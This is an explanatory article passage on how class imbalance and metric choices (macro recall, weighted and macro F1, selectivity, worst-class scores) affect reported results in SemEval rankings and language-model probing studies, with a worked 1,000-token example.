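In a 2017 SemEval task, 37 teams classified tweets as positive, negative or neutral. The organisers ranked the teams by macro recall and later published their predictions, so Opitz could recalculate the ranking with other metrics. The table gives scores, in percent, for four of the top eight systems. The accuracies and recalls together imply that class 2 holds a little under half the tweets.

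| System | Official rank | Macro recall | Accuracy | Macro F1 | Recall on classes 1, 2 and 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 1 (tied) | 68.1 | 65.1 | 65.4 | 82.9, 51.2, 70.2 |
| B | 1 (tied) | 68.1 | 65.8 | 66.0 | 87.8, 51.4, 65.2 |
| C | 3 | 67.6 | 66.1 | 66.0 | 81.7, 56.0, 65.2 |
| E | 5 | 66.9 | 66.4 | 66.0 | 69.8, 64.0, 66.8 |

System A shares first place on macro recall but is fifth of the eight on accuracy, and system E is the reverse. B, C and E tie on macro F1. The metrics disagree because A and B have very high recall on class 1 but get only about half of the largest class right, while E does about equally well on all three classes. Opitz argues that E may be the better choice if the mix of future tweets is uncertain. The overall scores are too close for any metric to strongly support a single winner, and Opitz suggests that organisers could name several.

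The official order may still have affected citations. System A's paper had 555 citations and B's had 271, although the two systems tied and B scored higher on most metrics. None of the other six had more than 30. Opitz only speculates that the order had an effect, and papers are cited for many other reasons.

### What probing papers print

*Does My Representation Capture X?* (2021), which introduces a toolkit for running probes, gives cross-entropy loss and accuracy as the standard metrics for a single probe. For comparing two probes, it gives selectivity, which is accuracy on the real task minus accuracy on a control task. None of these metrics is calculated for each class separately.

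Some researchers rescale selectivity, which makes it depend even more on the class mix. *Type and Complexity Signals in Multilingual Question Representations* (2025) compares each probe with controls trained on shuffled labels, which keep the class proportions. It divides the difference between the probe's accuracy and the control's by the control's accuracy, and treats values above 0.5 as a sign that the probe uses real linguistic patterns. With two equal classes and a control at 50% accuracy, a perfect probe scores 1.0. If one class has 90% of the items, a control that always predicts it has 90% accuracy, and a perfect probe scores only 0.11. A probe can exceed 0.5 only if its control's accuracy is below 67%.

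*Universal and Independent* (Serikov, Protasov and colleagues, 2022) used weighted F1 because most of its 1,927 probing tasks had unbalanced classes. The tasks cover 104 languages, and each is about a grammatical feature such as number or tense. But weighted F1 stays close to accuracy, so it doesn't solve the problem of imbalance. It also makes languages hard to compare. For a two-class feature, always predicting the more common value scores 0.93 if that value covers 95% of the sentences and 0.33 if it covers half. A language could therefore rank higher only because its sentences vary less in that feature.

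Macro F1 is a better answer, but without per-class scores it doesn't show why a result is low. Benito-Rodriguez, Nasufi and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Tokens in Language Models*, trained probes to recognise the genre of a text from the averaged activations of Mistral-7B. Their best macro F1 was 0.98 on generated texts with five genres and 0.71 on web texts with eight. They attribute the lower score to the larger number of classes and to similarities between genres. Class imbalance may also have contributed, since they report 214 texts for the rarest web genre and 6,992 for the most common. If the probe had an F1 of 0 on the rarest genre, the other seven would average 0.81.

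The most detailed class scores come from Li and Subramani (2025), in *Model Internal Sleuthing*. They trained classifiers on the activations of 25 language models to predict each word's lemma (its dictionary form) and its inflection, such as plural or past tense. They measured accuracy and macro F1, and based their main results on accuracy. An appendix lists accuracy for each inflection, calculated over the words that truly have it, so these scores are recall. It also gives the number of test words but no precision.

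These class scores qualify one of the study's conclusions. Li and Subramani conclude that models encode inflection linearly because a small neural network was barely more accurate than a linear classifier at predicting it. For the smaller BERT model, the class scores imply that overall accuracy was 96.4% with the linear classifier and 97.1% with the neural network. But the neural network raised recall from 76% to 94% on superlatives like "fastest" and from 82% to 91% on comparatives. Those two classes make up 1.3% of the English test words, so they hardly affect the gap in overall accuracy.

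The activations may therefore encode rare inflections less linearly than common ones. The linear classifier could also be the cause, because it fits the labels by least squares, which can miss a class that lies between two others even when linear boundaries would separate all three. A softmax probe trained on the same activations would help distinguish these explanations.

### Software settings that change a score

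Two researchers can get different scores from identical predictions, for example because their confusion matrices are laid out differently. Opitz puts predicted classes in rows, whereas scikit-learn puts true classes there. Reading the matrix of the 1,000-token example the wrong way round changes recall on "cause" from 0.10 to 0.50, and macro recall from 0.63 to 0.78. Accuracy and macro F1 stay the same, so checking them doesn't reveal the mistake, but comparing the row totals with the stated supports does.

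Scores differ more when a probe never predicts a class, which leaves that class's precision undefined. In the version of the example where the probe never predicts "cause", macro precision is 0.62 if the software counts the missing value as 0, 0.95 if it counts it as 1, and 0.93 if it leaves the class out. Leaving the class out of macro F1 as well would raise that score from 0.61 to 0.91, and it would no longer reflect the probe's total failure on "cause".

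A class that is absent from the test set can sharply lower macro-averaged scores. Suppose the example's label set also included "time", but no test token had that label. If the probe never predicts "time", scikit-learn's default macro F1 ignores the class. If the probe predicts "time" for a single "other" token, the class enters the average with an F1 of 0, and one error in 1,000 tokens lowers macro F1 from 0.66 to 0.50. Scikit-learn's balanced accuracy and macro-averaged recall are otherwise the same score, but balanced accuracy leaves out the empty class and stays at 0.63, while macro-averaged recall counts it as 0 and falls to 0.47.

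Finally, researchers must decide how to count words that the tokenizer splits. Li and Subramani report that GPT-2's tokenizer splits 42% of the words in their English data, Llama 3.1's 36% and BERT's 7%. If each piece is scored separately, every model is tested on a different mix of classes. In the example, splitting every name into two pieces and giving both pieces the same label would raise the precision of "name" from 0.89 to 0.94 without changing the probe.

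Counting whole words avoids this, but there are several ways to get one set of activations per word. Li and Subramani use the activations of the word's last piece, while Bei and colleagues average the activations of all its pieces in their study of *Pride and Prejudice*. The choice can affect results, particularly for classes with many long or unusual words, so a paper should state it.

### A full report for the 1,000-token example

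Most of what a reader needs fits into one table. The columns after support give each class's row of the confusion matrix. The ranges in brackets are 95% Wilson intervals. The last column gives the F1 a class would get if every token were assigned its label.

| Class | Support | Labelled "other" | Labelled "name" | Labelled "cause" | Recall | Precision | F1 | F1 of always giving this label |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
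| other | 900 (90%) | 890 | 8 | 2 | 0.99 (0.98–0.99) | 0.96 (0.95–0.97) | 0.98 | 0.95 |
| name | 80 (8%) | 16 | 64 | 0 | 0.80 (0.70–0.87) | 0.89 (0.80–0.94) | 0.84 | 0.15 |
| cause | 20 (2%) | 18 | 0 | 2 | 0.10 (0.03–0.30) | 0.50 (0.15–0.85) | 0.17 | 0.04 |

The last column changes how the F1 scores look. The 0.98 on "other" is only 3 points above a labeller that knows nothing, and the 0.84 on "name" is 69 points above one. The overall scores need a baseline too:

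| Overall score | Probe | Always "other" |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | 0.956 (0.94–0.97) | 0.90 |
| Macro recall | 0.63 (0.58–0.68) | 0.33 |
| Macro F1 (mean of class F1s) | 0.66 | 0.32 |

Opitz recommends printing accuracy and macro recall together. Readers can calculate most other overall scores from the counts, including kappa and MCC.

The counts don't show how the researcher trained and scored the probe, so the report needs a short note. For this example it might read: "We trained a linear softmax probe with unweighted cross-entropy loss. Each word gets the label with the highest probability. For words split into several tokens, we averaged the activations. No document appears in both the training and test sets. We used one random seed. The intervals treat words as independent." Because of that last assumption, the true ranges are probably wider. A second set of class scores, from a probe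 trained with balanced weights, would help to show how much of the failure on "cause" comes from the decision rule.

A real probing study also needs a column for a control's score on each class, which an invented example can't provide. Ideally, the control is a classifier that is given only the identity of the word it is labelling.

An abstract can give the main result in one sentence, such as "The probe labels 95.6% of tokens correctly, against 90% for always predicting 'other', and finds 64 of 80 names but only 2 of 20 causes." Researchers can also publish a file with each test token's true label, predicted label and probabilities. Opitz could recalculate the 2017 ranking only because the teams' predictions were available.

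### When there are dozens of classes

A table of class scores has one row per class, but the number of cells in a confusion matrix is the square of the number of classes. The matrix for the 37 classes of OntoNotes 5.0 has 1,369 cells. One for the 7,848 lemmas in Li and Subramani's English data would have more than 61 million, nearly all of them empty. Comparing many models and layers multiplies these numbers again. Researchers can put the full results in an appendix or a data file, but the main text needs a summary that shows when the probe fails on a class.

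A report can give the score of the worst class. Dentan, Buscaldi and Vanier (2025), in *Guess or Recall?*, used this score to compare schemes for sorting passages that a language model has memorised from its training data. They trained image-style neural networks to classify the model's attention weights, which record how strongly each token draws on earlier ones. They chose the lowest F1 of any class as their main metric to penalise schemes with even one class that the networks could not recognise.

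An existing scheme with four classes got 64.7%. It scored lowest on the class for passages that the model had supposedly memorised after seeing them only a few times, and Dentan and colleagues conclude that this is not a distinct kind of memorisation. The best scheme with four classes got 72.8%, and the best with three got 89.0%. Random guessing scores higher with three classes than with four, so they rescaled the scores to make random guessing get 0, which gave 63.7% for four classes and 83.6% for three.

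The lowest score worked well there because every class had the same number of test examples, 2,000 for each network. When classes are rare, the lowest score partly reflects chance. If a probe had a true recall of 0.90 on each of 37 classes with 20 test tokens each, the lowest observed recall would typically be about 0.75. A paper that reports a worst class should therefore also name the class and give its number of test tokens and the confidence interval for its score.

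A report can also give the spread of scores over classes, which Opitz suggests when there are too many classes to list. The table shows what the spread adds, using Li and Subramani's scores for eight English inflections. It compares their linear classifiers on two models, with each class's recall averaged over the model's layers. The summary rows are calculated from the printed class scores.

| | Qwen2.5-1.5B-Instruct | Pythia-6.9B |
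|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | 94.5% | 96.9% |
| Macro recall | 85% | 94% |
| Standard deviation of the class recalls | 14 points | 4 points |
| Lowest recall | 63% (superlative) | 89% (third person) |
| Recall on classes with under 3% of the words | 73% | 89% |

Accuracy differs by less than 3 points between the models, but the standard deviation across classes is more than three times as large for the Qwen model. Like the lowest score, the standard deviation is affected by noise from small classes, and it doesn't show which classes score poorly.

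The last row gives the score for a frequency band, which is a group of all classes within a certain range of sizes. Bands show whether rare classes do worse, and each has more test tokens than a single rare class. But researchers have to state how they combine the classes. The Qwen model's 73% comes from pooling all 377 words in the band, two-thirds of which are third-person verbs, while the unweighted mean of the three classes' recalls is 68%.

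Classes can also be grouped by meaning or grammar. Li and Subramani group lemmas by part of speech, and four of their nine English groups have only one test word. Recall on such a group is either 0 or 1 at any one layer, so the averages in their tables for these groups mostly show at how many layers the classifier got that word right. They also find that the classifiers do worse on rarer words. Grouping lemmas by how often they occur in the training data would test this more directly.

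Grouping by grammatical phenomenon works better when each phenomenon has plenty of examples. *Linear representations of grammaticality in neural language models* (2026) uses BLiMP, a benchmark of paired grammatical and ungrammatical sentences with a separate data set for each phenomenon. Overall, probes detected the difference less well than a simple comparison of the probabilities that the language model gives the two sentences, but on some phenomena the probes did better for nearly all the models.
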